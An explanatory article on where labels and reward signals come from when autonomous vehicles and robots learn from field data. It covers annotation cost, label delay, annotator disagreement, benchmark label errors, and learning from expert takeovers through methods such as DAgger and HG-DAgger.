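# Supervision and reward signals for labelling online training data in safety-critical autonomous systems

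## What counts as a label when a machine learns in the field

Supervision and reward signals are the information from which a machine-learning system learns what it should have done. Before a self-driving car, drone or robot goes into service, its developers supply this information by gathering examples, labelling each one with the right answer and training a model on the result. The machine then goes on collecting data in use, and an autonomous car can produce thousands of camera frames a minute, none of them labelled. For the machine to learn from those frames, someone or something has to label them, and the choice of source affects both what the machine can learn and how badly the learning can go wrong.

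The choice of label matters most in a safety-critical system, whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, destroy equipment or property, or severely harm the environment. A film recommender that learns from wrong labels suggests dull films, but a car that does so may brake needlessly on a motorway or fail to brake for a child.

### Labels, rewards and shifting data

In this field, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering angle. Its adjustable numbers, often millions of them, are called parameters. A label is the output recorded as correct for one input. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the standard example of handwritten digits. Each image comes with a label from 0 to 9, and training adjusts the parameters until the model's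 outputs match the labels. In driving, the label for one moment might be "pedestrian" or "brake".

A reward function assigns a number to what the system did, without specifying what it should have done. In the standard notation, which Ellis and colleagues also set out, it is R(s, a, s′), where s is the situation before the action, a is the action and s′ is the situation that followed. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time. The label "brake" names the right action, whereas a reward of −1 for driving on does not show whether braking, swerving or slowing gently would have been better. The learning method has to try the alternatives or estimate their value to determine this.

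A supervision signal is any information about what a learning system should have output or how well it did, including labels and rewards. Online training data are data that a system collects while in use and learns from, whether immediately or much later.

Developers want this kind of learning because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now meets. *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues, 2021) lists new backgrounds, noise and changed lighting as causes. The task stays the same while the inputs change. Ellis and colleagues add that the range of possible situations is so large that a fielded system will probably have to act in some it never met in training. A high test-set score can be misleading here, because relying on it assumes that most future data will resemble past data.

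### Learning on board and learning between releases

Engineers use "learning in the field" for two different practices. In one, on-board learning, the model's parameters change inside the machine as data arrive. Shaheen and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which a human drives along an unfamiliar road while a neural network predicts a steering value from each camera image. The software compares the prediction with what the driver did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A few minutes of this are enough to adapt to a new road. A long straight stretch would give the network too many near-identical examples, so the designers keep left turns, right turns and straight driving in separate memory buffers. The survey also covers a drone controller that learns new flight paths in the air. Its training targets come from a table of rules that experts wrote in advance. One rule,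 for instance, cuts the control signal sharply if the tracking error is negative and still falling.

*OEL-AD* (2025) takes its labels from the car's own perception module, without human input. When the car's planned trajectories become too uncertain, the software compares its forecasts for the nearby objects that matter to the plan with where the perception module places those objects at the next time step, then updates the model on the error.

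The other practice is the periodic release, in which vehicles in service only record data, and the developer trains a new version on servers and tests it before sending it to the fleet. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends that cars record selected events, such as emergency braking and close encounters, and that new recordings trigger training jobs that produce candidate models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the American robotaxi company's cycle. A model named the Critic searches the driving logs for poor behaviour. The company generates a better alternative for each event, trains the driving model on it and runs the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone. The company deploys the new version only after its safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk".

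Periodic releases allow time to check an update, but they do not ensure that it improves the system. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two driving planners (the software that chooses a car's path) on newly added expert driving, one group of scenarios after another, and compared the results with the planner already in service. Across 24 runs, no update method measurably improved on the existing planner in simulated driving. For one of the planners, half of the twelve final models matched the recorded trajectories more closely than the old version did, yet all twelve drove worse. The result shows that expert examples alone do not guarantee better driving, but it does not show that real fleets deteriorate, because the "new" data came from an existing public collection.

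Some designs mix the two practices. *FrameScope* (Zhu and Yoon, 2025) retrains the perception model on the car's own graphics processor during idle periods and gets labels for a few selected frames from a larger model in the cloud. It keeps training out of the cloud mainly to save bandwidth, because each update would send every car about 30 megabytes for a small object detector or 160 for a larger one. The cloud service would also have to track which version each car runs. *AdaptAV*, an earlier design, trains in the cloud on the car's most recent images and continuously updates the vision model on the vehicle. For safety, where the model is trained matters less than whether anybody tests the changed model before it controls a vehicle.

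Road-vehicle regulators favour tested software releases over learning inside the vehicle. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains that these rules assume no learning inside the vehicle that changes its driving in real time. A document on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, treats any retrained system as a new version, which needs fresh validation and a controlled software update. For a car, online training data therefore usually means data that the vehicle collects now and that is used later to train a model on a server. The rules do not cover drones or warehouse robots.

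### A plastic bag or a rock

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a suburban road at dusk. A grey, crumpled object the size of a football lies 40 metres ahead, just under three seconds away. It may be a plastic bag, which the car can safely drive over, or a rock, which could break a wheel or throw the car into the oncoming lane. Few objects like it appeared in the training data. The two possible mistakes differ in severity, as Ellis and colleagues point out in the case of a pedestrian, where a needless stop is likely to do less harm than a collision.

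An expert is a person or trusted controller, outside the learning model, whose judgement serves as the standard. An expert who reviews the recording afterwards could write "rock", which is a label for the software that recognises objects, or "brake", which is a label for the software that decides what to do. If the object was actually a bag, "rock" was wrong, but "brake" may still have been right, because a careful driver could not have told the difference at forty metres. The reviewer could also answer yes or no to whether the car behaved as it should. Ellis and colleagues class this as learning from evaluation, and the answer is closer to a reward than to a label.

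When a safety driver hits the brake, the log records an intervention, which is an expert's takeover of control while the system is operating. In *DTCCL* (2025), a study of autonomous buses, the status changes from "cruise" to "off", and the bus saves sensor recordings, its own motion and the human's corrective action from a window before and after the change. The record shows that the driver braked but not why. The recorded braking also starts later than the model should have braked, because people take time to react. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) therefore treats human corrections as imperfect and computes better targets for the moments before the takeover.

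A reward comes after the event. One lane-following system in the survey by Shaheen and colleagues was rewarded for the distance it travelled without infractions. Under that rule, a car that drives over a bag scores well and one that hits a rock scores badly, even though both made the same decision on the same evidence. Stopping for a bag reduces the rewarded distance by a few metres. Waymo gives rewards and penalties in its simulator, where hitting a rock causes no physical damage.

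In self-supervision, labels come from another measurement, such as a bump or a later view of the same scene. If a car's wheels pass over an object and an accelerometer registers a jolt, the software can go back to the image from three seconds earlier and label the object "solid". If the accelerometer registers no jolt, the software can label it "soft", but the car has to hit the object to get either label.

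The model has already classified the object as a bag with 93% confidence. Software that stores this output as though it were correct creates a pseudo-label. It can do this for every frame with almost no extra work, but if the object was a rock, training on the pseudo-label reinforces the mistake.

### Three questions to put to any signal

For the object on the road, the short answers below address whether the signal is independent of the model being trained, when it arrives, and which situations it never covers.

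| Signal | Independent of the model? | When does it arrive? | What does it never cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's "brake" | Yes, unless the reviewer starts from the model's guess | Hours to weeks later | Recordings that nobody picks for review |
| Takeover | Largely | Within seconds | Dangers the driver misses; trips without a driver |
| Reward | Depends on what computes the score | After the outcome | Harms that the scoring rule leaves out |
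| Jolt | Yes | As the wheels cross the object | Objects that the car avoids |
| "Bag, 93% sure" | No | Almost at once | Kinds of object the model has no name for |

Independence matters because a signal can correct a model only if it can differ from the model's output. If a car's model takes a rock for a bag, the jolt from driving over it can reveal the error, whereas feeding the model's stored output back as a label would repeat it. Many real arrangements are only partly independent. The cloud model that Zhu and Yoon use is more accurate than the one on the car, but two models that learned from similar pictures may well make the same mistake. Shaheen and colleagues describe connected cars that exchange labels and settle on one by majority vote, which would help little if every car ran the same software.

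Waymo's Critic is harder to judge. Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that without a discerning Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the company said in 2025 that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could reappear in all three. Waymo also uses rider feedback and the judgement of human experts, which are less likely to share that blind spot.

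A signal's timing limits which kind of learning can use it. On-board learning can use only signals that arrive within moments, such as the next camera frame, a jolt, or the driver braking. Training between software releases can use all of these, as well as labels that reviewers add later. Late signals create the problem of credit assignment. If the penalty for hitting a rock comes three seconds after the rock first appeared, the learning method has to work out which of the outputs in between led to the collision.

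Gaps in coverage are the hardest problem to notice because nothing in the data shows that a label is missing. A cautious car that steers round every doubtful object never records whether driving over one would cause a jolt, so it gets no evidence that some of them were bags. Shaheen and colleagues observe that developers mostly train autonomous vehicles on data from normal conditions, which contain no emergency stops or cars drifting off the road. They describe a method that collects such cases from a safety driver's interventions. The method cannot work without a safety driver, and Waymo reported in 2025 that its fully autonomous mileage already far exceeded its manual driving data.

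### The problem as a 2021 survey stated it

Most of these signals were familiar by 2021, when Shaheen and colleagues briefly described the labelling of online training data. They called labelling "highly tedious" and wrote that developers mostly use outside experts for safety-critical conditions. They added that a reward function also helps a system understand its environment automatically, and that self-supervision lets it derive abstract rules about that environment from sensor data.

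The passage gives no measurements for any of these claims. It cites sources for those about rewards and self-supervision, but not for those about tedium and experts. It does not estimate how often a system needs an expert, or how often a reward or a sensor gives the wrong answer. Its list also omits the model's own predictions, although elsewhere the survey describes one scene classifier as highly tolerant of incorrect pseudo-labels. The claim about tedium is the easiest of the four to test, because the hours and cost of human labelling can be measured.

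## Why labelling field data is expensive

A single camera recording ten frames a second produces 288,000 frames in an eight-hour day. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a widely used collection of street images, annotators outlined the objects in 5,000 images, and each image took more than an hour and a half on average to label and check. At an hour and a half per frame, labelling one day of footage from that camera would take 432,000 hours, or about a year's work for 240 people.

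Nobody labels every frame, since neighbouring frames look almost the same. Labelling one frame in 1,000 still takes 432 hours, about eleven weeks for one full-time annotator. It also leaves 100 seconds between labelled frames, so a hazard that stays in view for three seconds has a 3% chance of appearing in a labelled frame.

### The price of detail

Fine labels for a Cityscapes image take an hour and a half because the outlines are accurate to the pixel. Rougher labels take far less time. Cityscapes also has 20,000 coarsely labelled images, with a limit of seven minutes per image, and the coarse labels matched the fine ones on 97% of the pixels they covered. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) estimated that boxes and tags would take about three minutes for a Cityscapes image, assuming seven seconds to draw a box around an object and one second to note that a class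 such as "road" or "sky" is present. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled stretches of street in three dimensions, and software transferred the labels to the images. A stretch of about 240 frames took three hours, or 45 seconds a frame.

Difficult scenes are more expensive to label because they take longer. Labelling the 2,500 driving images in *MUSES* (2024) took 11,827 hours, or nearly five hours per image, ranging from three hours for an easy scene to eight hours and forty minutes for a very hard one. About 47% of the total time went to quality control, in which a second annotator checked the first one's drawing for mistakes.

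| Type of label | Time per frame | Time for one camera's day (288,000 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| One tag for the image | 1 second | 80 hours |
| 3D labels carried over to images | 45 seconds | 3,600 hours |
| Boxes and tags | 3 minutes | 14,400 hours |
| Coarse outlines | 7 minutes | 33,600 hours |
| Pixel-accurate outlines, Cityscapes | 1.5 hours | 432,000 hours |
| Pixel-accurate outlines, MUSES | 4.7 hours | about 1.36 million hours |

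The most expensive labels in the table cost thousands of times more than the cheapest, so the cost of labelling depends heavily on what the label is for. A box may be enough to teach a car that a pedestrian is ahead, but it does not show exactly where the kerb begins. Developers interviewed for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) agreed that cost rises linearly with the amount of data and exponentially with the quality of the labels. This was their impression, not a measurement, but labelling times for Cityscapes also suggest that cost rises steeply with quality, since a coarse label for an image took seven minutes and a detailed one took ninety.

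### Scarce annotators and rare hazards

Labelling also requires people who can do it well. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about labelling for automated driving with 20 specialists from six companies and four research organisations. The interviewees described annotation as low-paid work that fails to attract experts, so companies train generalists for each project and then lose many of them. Some teams could label only 20% of the data they had collected. One interviewee described a cut in manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%, and another said that repairing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly would have. These are individual recollections, but several of them describe annotators responding to a shortage by skipping unusual cases to meet their quotas.

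Unusual cases often matter most for safety. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a rare event with severe consequences can weigh as much as a frequent one with mild consequences. Random sampling hardly ever finds rare events. If a hazard appears in one frame in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 labelled frames has a less than 10% chance of including it. Finding one example would take 100,000 labels on average, or 150,000 hours at the Cityscapes pace of 1.5 hours per frame.

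When hazards are rare, choosing the right moments to label saves more than labelling each moment faster, so developers search before they label. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes a dataset built from dashcam recordings triggered by hard braking or sudden acceleration. Even after that filter, annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of videos to produce 1,500 clips, half of them collisions or near-collisions. The filter made the search feasible, but it excludes any near miss in which the car neither braked nor accelerated sharply. The team also excluded events involving pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, so the review produced no labels for some of the most vulnerable road users.

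### Labels that arrive late

If wet leaves cover the roads for two weeks in autumn and annotators take three weeks to return their labels, the model learns about the leaves after they have gone and has no labels yet for the conditions that replaced them. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang et al., 2023) measured how such a delay affects a model that learns from a changing stream of images. At each step, the model classified a new batch of 64 or 128 images, then received the labels for an earlier batch and trained on them. The study tested delays of 0, 10, 50 and 100 steps on four image collections arranged in order of time.

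On the largest collection, 39 million photographs that the model had to match to places, accuracy was 20.2% without delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. The first ten steps of delay caused about half of that loss. On photographs of landmarks, accuracy fell 7.9 percentage points with a delay of ten steps and only about 1.5 more by 100. On satellite images, whose content changed more slowly, it fell 2.8 points at ten steps. The fourth collection, of yearbook portraits, shows most clearly how delay reduces accuracy. When men's appearance changed markedly in the 1970s, the accuracy of the model without delay fell briefly and recovered. With a delay of 10 or 50 steps, accuracy fell further and took longer to recover.

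Extra computing power recovered only part of the loss. The researchers also tried using the new images before their labels arrived, through pseudo-labels and test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. With the same computing budget, both methods did worse than training on the late labels for the place and landmark photographs, and gave small gains only on the portraits. Retraining on old labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones worked better, but this method depends on similar images having appeared before. It recovered the whole loss on landmarks at a delay of ten steps, but only 16% of the loss on the place photographs at 100 steps, and almost nothing on the portraits.

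The percentages do not carry over to a car, because none of the four collections shows driving and a "step" is a batch of images, not a length of time. The experiment does show that a delay does more harm when conditions change quickly relative to labelling time. Late labels are more useful for snow, which returns the next winter, than for a temporary road layout, which may be gone before the labels arrive.

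### Where competent people disagree

Adding annotators does not always make labels more certain. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports that when its in-house annotator labelled some images twice, the same region in one picture was "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. Two outside annotators also relabelled images the in-house annotator had done, and their labels differed from the originals on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. For the first of them, most of the difference came from objects left out. The outside annotators marked an average of 16 regions per image, compared with the in-house annotator's 29. Much of the gap therefore reflected effort rather than judgement.

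Written rules reduce such differences, but long or unclear rules create other problems. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion study with the same 20 participants, reports that one specialist objected to 140-page guidelines. Another worked with guidelines that never settled which pedestrians counted as "relevant", leaving doubt about cases such as someone on a scooter. A developer interviewed for *Automotive Perception Software Development* considered confusion over classes worse than imprecise outlines, because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same specification differently and given one type of object different classes in different images.

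Some labelling questions, such as when braking becomes right, have no exact answer. Unlike an object's outline, that moment isn't visible in the image. Moura and colleagues call it highly subjective and note that earlier datasets start the danger at different points, such as when the other vehicle first appears or when an accident seems inevitable. They asked ten annotators to mark the time in each clip and kept the second-latest answer. In *BADAS*, a later study from the same company, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) asked ten annotators with certificates in defensive driving to mark when they would have acted, and kept the median. The same ten answers could therefore produce different labels under the two rules.

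Across 726 collisions in the BADAS study, the median moment to act came 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% of the moments fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, that range is about 10 to 48 metres before the collision. This spread is between events, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement between annotators, but it shows that no fixed distance or time could replace their judgement. Two annotators who differ by half a second give opposite labels to five frames from a ten-frame-a-second camera, and a model has to learn when to brake from those frames. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty at the carmaker Li Auto, where annotators' differing tolerance for risk made the labels around the braking decision less clear.

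One way to handle disagreement between annotators is to record it in a soft label. If seven of eleven people call a grey object on the road a rock and four call it a bag, the soft label stores 64% "rock" and 36% "bag". A model trained on this label can learn that the picture is ambiguous, but the developer has to pay for eleven answers instead of one.

Class definitions also change after labelling. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets do not contain and which a detector would generally report as pedestrians. Adding a class for them means checking every "pedestrian" label to find the riders. *MSeg* (2021) merged several image collections under one set of classes. Some collections had a single class "person" where others separated pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Splitting 31 such classes meant relabelling 221,323 outlined regions. At an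 assumed ten seconds per region, a single pass would take about 615 hours.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Bad labels in the training data make a model worse, and bad labels in the test data make its measured performance inaccurate. If annotators overlooked a pedestrian in a test image, a correct detection counts as a false alarm and a missed one goes unpenalised. Abrecht and colleagues add that poor labels can make a model look better or worse than it is, whether people, sensors or other models produced them.

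In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors are by relabelling four standard image collections, with at least eleven people judging each object. They found 5% more objects in Cityscapes and 60% more in KITTI, an older street-scene collection. The KITTI figure overstates the original annotators' carelessness, because they had deliberately marked some regions as "don't care". Missing objects that were at least 40 pixels high, and on which at least 80% of annotators agreed, amounted to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Wrong class names were much rarer than missing objects. Expert reviewers estimated that the new labels still missed 3.8% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

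With the new labels, the detector RT-DETR-L fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on KITTI, on a 100-point accuracy score, while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. This reversal would matter to a developer choosing between the two, though it is an exception among rankings that Penquitt and colleagues describe as largely stable across their tests. Detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned its annotators' convention of ignoring certain regions, which a general-purpose detector had not, so a high score on the old test partly measured agreement with the annotators' conventions.

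Careful annotators can also make errors that a majority vote won't catch, because everyone using the same procedure would make the same mistake. A rotating laser scanner takes about a tenth of a second to sweep the scene, and in that time a car at motorway speed moves three metres. If an annotator fits a box to laser points from one moment in the sweep and the dataset timestamps the box at another, the label puts the car in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) examined ten sequences from each of three datasets and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of position, mostly along the direction of travel. The error tended to grow with speed and was no smaller for nearby vehicles.

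Randomly shifting the test labels of one dataset by amounts of that size lowered a leading detector's score from 30.5 to 26.0. Its lead over the previous best method had been 2.3 points, so label errors of this size could decide which of two models appears better. The experiment shows how sensitive the test is to label errors, but not how they would affect a car's driving, since nobody retrained a model on corrected labels.

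### What better models have made cheap

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, can now outline and name objects in seconds, but they have made labels cheap only for common, clearly visible things that already have an agreed name. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that current models significantly reduce the manual effort of relabelling a large image collection. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes industrial pipelines in which large models running outside the vehicle draft labels for 3D objects, lanes, traffic lights and signs.

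The same two works show that some labelling still needs people. The ImageNet team hired an expert to tell apart several weasel-like animals, and had to work out what some of the classes meant before people or models could apply them correctly. Abbaspour and colleagues still have experts verify hard scenes, such as those with bad weather or road users hiding one another. Using a model to draft outlines also does not settle whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian, or when a careful driver would have braked for the grey object at dusk.

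Checking also limits how much time automatic labelling can save. In the MUSES figures, quality control took almost half of the hours. If a model drew every outline without human help and people checked them as thoroughly as before, the total hours would fall by only about half. To save more, developers have to check less or find a way to check only the labels likely to be wrong.

Models can help with that search too. *AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models, which process images and text together, to look for faulty labels, and found 39 real errors in KITTI's test set. Penquitt and colleagues got less encouraging results in a larger trial, which compared several automatic methods on real labelling errors. The simplest method did best. It ranks a detector's disagreements with the existing labels by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes, at its best setting, 28% of the cases it flagged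 were real errors, and it found 44% of all the errors. A reviewer would therefore check between three and four cases for each error found and still miss more than half of the errors. Reviewing every disagreement would catch almost all of them, but would take about 67 checks for each error. The specialised methods had done well in earlier studies on artificial errors, but real errors were harder to find.

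Suggested labels also influence the people checking them more than cost estimates allow for. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators judge the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised average support for that class by 6.1 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 16.8 points for kitchen objects in a collection of everyday photographs, but had no such effect on KITTI. The suggestions came from an earlier human annotator, but someone checking a machine's label is in the same position. One specialist interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues had seen annotators approve automatic labels because they trusted the tool too much. A label approved in this way is recorded as human-checked, although it may be only slightly independent of the model.

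## Expert corrections as labels

Experts who supervise a machine produce labels as they work. When a safety driver brakes for a grey object at dusk, the car logs the camera images and the driver's response, so nobody has to annotate them. These labels are harder to interpret than they look because experts correct machines in several ways, and each leaves different evidence.

### What an expert's response reveals

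A retrospective label, such as the reviewer's "brake" for the dusk recording, is an expert's later judgement of what the machine should have done in a recorded state (its situation at one moment). The reviewer can replay the scene and label any frame, including those from uneventful driving, but never finds out how the car would have responded.

A live correction is an action that an expert supplies while the machine is running and still has at least partial control. For example, an instructor might turn a spare steering wheel while software records its angle but doesn't pass it on to the car. The log then shows how the instructor would have steered at every moment, but the model steers the car, so the instructor gets no feedback from turning the wheel.

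A takeover log shows when the expert stepped in and what the expert did with full control, but the reason has to be inferred. *Improving While Deployed* used logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Anyone who treated every takeover as a near-accident would misread many of them.

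A takeover also supplies a comparison, since the expert presumably preferred their own action to the machine's. *TakeAD* (2025) describes training a driving model on such pairs, with the expert's action marked as preferred and the model's as rejected. *CoReVLA* (2025) reports refining a model on preferences drawn from drivers' takeovers in an immersive simulator.

An expert's silence is much weaker evidence than a correction. If the safety driver lets the car roll over the grey object, the driver may have recognised a plastic bag, been checking a mirror or trusted the car to brake. At most, silence shows that an attentive expert saw no need to act yet, not that the model chose the best action. Some methods still learn from it. *Improving While Deployed* keeps the car's own driving as the training target during uneventful stretches, but treats the six seconds before each takeover as unreliable.

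### How small errors compound

The simplest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The demonstrations include only the states that the expert's driving led to. A careful driver stays near the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car close to the kerb, or of how to steer back from there. Once a small steering error puts the car near the kerb, the model is more likely to err again, and the next error takes the car further from the states in the training data.

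Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it stays on the expert's path. It will leave that path at least once in about 63% of runs. If it recovers immediately each time, it averages one wrong step per run. If every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it averages about 37.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general limit that the model's total cost can exceed the expert's by at most T²ε. Here T is the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the model's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. The limit holds because the chances of a first error at each step add up to at most Tε, and that error can raise the cost of at most T steps.

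With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because a 100-step run cannot cost more than that. With a 0.1% error rate, the bound falls to 10. The bound assumes only that the costs stay within their range and that ε measures or overestimates how often the model disagrees with the expert. It describes a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of the run's length.

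Current driving models also encounter situations in use that their demonstrations rarely covered. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined SimLingo, a camera-based model that learned from recorded expert driving in a simulator. Near-collisions were rare in its training data but frequent once it drove by itself, and 53 of the 68 failed runs they analysed involved a collision. More demonstrations of smooth driving would not have shown the model how to get out of a near-collision.

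### Labels for the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues' answer, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is to ask the expert about the states that the learner itself gets into. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first model on the recording.
2. The model performs the task and the software records every state it visits. In some versions the expert's action still controls a share of the steps, and this share shrinks from round to round.
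3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each recorded state.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the developer keeps the model that does best in validation.

If the first model drifts towards the kerb, the second round of data contains views from beside the kerb, each labelled with the expert's steering back towards the centre. The bound on the extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

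| | Behavioural cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the extra cost | T²ε | uTε plus a constant |
| With T = 100 and ε = 1% | 100 | u × 1 plus a constant |
| Where ε counts errors | States the expert visits | States the successive models visit |
| Work for the expert | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, then an answer for every state visited |

The two bounds use different error rates. A model that errs in 1% of the expert's states may well err more often in the messier states it reaches itself, and DAgger's ε is the error rate of the best single model across all the states reached this way. The theorem also requires the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) to be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally do not meet this condition. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u times T, and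 the simplest form of the result assumes unlimited data in each round. The guarantee covers the best model in the series, which may not be the last.

The size of u matters most for safety. If a car drifts within its lane, an expert can correct it in a second or two, so u is small and the bound stays near 1 in the example. If the car has pulled out in front of a lorry, the expert may be unable to prevent the crash, so u can approach T and the bound rises back towards T²ε. DAgger's mathematical advantage is therefore greatest for mistakes that an expert could still correct, and it can vanish for fatal ones.

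DAgger worked well in two video games, where mistakes did little harm. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from small camera images, with a person supplying the correct joystick position. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were nearly all alike. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. In the second game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned player often got stuck against one. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and its player learned to get free.

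### Letting the person decide when to take over

In DAgger's simplest form, a partly trained model has full control while it collects data, and the expert only supplies labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this is unsafe in a real car and also makes the labels worse, because people steer by watching how a vehicle responds to them, and here it does not respond. In the mixed version, either the expert's action or the model's is applied at random at each step. To the driver, this can feel like a delay in the controls, which encourages overcorrection. Switching between two controllers can also make the system unstable, even when each controller is stable on its own.

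In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the human expert decides when control switches. The model drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes control, brings the vehicle back to safety and returns control when ready. The software stores only the expert's actions during these recoveries and adds them to the training data. The expert has uninterrupted control throughout each recorded stretch, so the actions should resemble normal driving.

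Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each method started with the same model, trained on 10,000 expert labels, and refined it over five rounds of about 2,000 more labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, as the model's share of control grew, and Kelly and colleagues suspected that apparent lag had spoiled the labels. They then tested a real car among virtual obstacles, with a safety driver on board. Behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures from the road, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. The collision rates for behavioural cloning and DAgger were each about one per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treated these results only as grounds for further testing.

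HG-DAgger relies on the supervisor to notice danger and act in time. Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable where an expert cannot do this quickly. In the BADAS collisions, the median moment to act came 1.70 seconds before impact, which leaves a supervisor little time to notice that the car has not reacted. An automatic rule can also trigger requests for help, but the rule must then detect the danger itself.

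### The seconds before a takeover

Human gating also leaves the states in which a mistake develops unlabelled. DAgger has the expert label every state the model visits, whereas HG-DAgger records no expert action until the person takes over. DAgger's guarantee therefore does not directly apply to HG-DAgger. A model that copies only the recovery may learn to brake hard in an emergency without learning to slow down earlier.

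In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving model to write a short statement of what it should do and then plan a path to match. They have no expert action to copy for the second before each takeover, so they train the model to write a warning for that period, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. In simulated driving, the average time to collision was 11.76% longer than SimLingo's. The expert was a rule-based program that knew the exact position of everything in the simulator, and the full method also included reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about what a model can learn from human takeovers.

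Another option is to ask the expert for an action in each of those earlier states, but its answer may come too late to prevent the crash. Zhong and colleagues tried this with the same rule-based program and calculated that 44.91% of its plans in the last 20 frames before a crash, about one second, would still lead to a collision. Over the last 40 frames, 28.45% would. The program mostly responded to danger by braking along its existing route. When the researchers let it swerve and choose among several speeds, the share of failing plans in the last 20 frames fell to 30.51%. Even this improved expert found a plan that avoided the collision in only 58.0% of states in the final 0.4 seconds, compared with 95.4% between 1.6 and 2 seconds before impact.

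These figures are based on predictions that assume other road users do not react, but they show why "what the expert would have done" can be a poor label. Once a crash is unavoidable, the expert's action is no better an example than any other action. Labels from slightly earlier are more useful. When Zhong and colleagues left out all examples from before the takeover, their model's success rate in simulated driving fell from 73.29% to 67.73%.

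A correct label can also be impossible to learn from. A safety driver may brake for a cyclist who is visible in the mirror but not to the model's cameras, so the training example pairs "brake" with what looks like an empty road. Zhong and colleagues limited their expert to responding to road users within the model's view, and dropped the examples before a crash if the other party was out of view. Without this restriction, the success rate was 2.93 points lower.

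*Improving While Deployed* is the closest of these studies to ordinary use, because its 11,162 takeovers came from drivers and safety testers in real cars. To improve on the recorded corrections, the researchers generated alternative paths for each moment in the six seconds before a takeover. Some were the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others were variations on the model's plans, in case the takeover was unnecessary. A scoring model, trained on expert driving and the takeovers themselves, ranked the alternatives. The best one replaced the recorded path only if it scored clearly higher, which happened for about a third of these moments.

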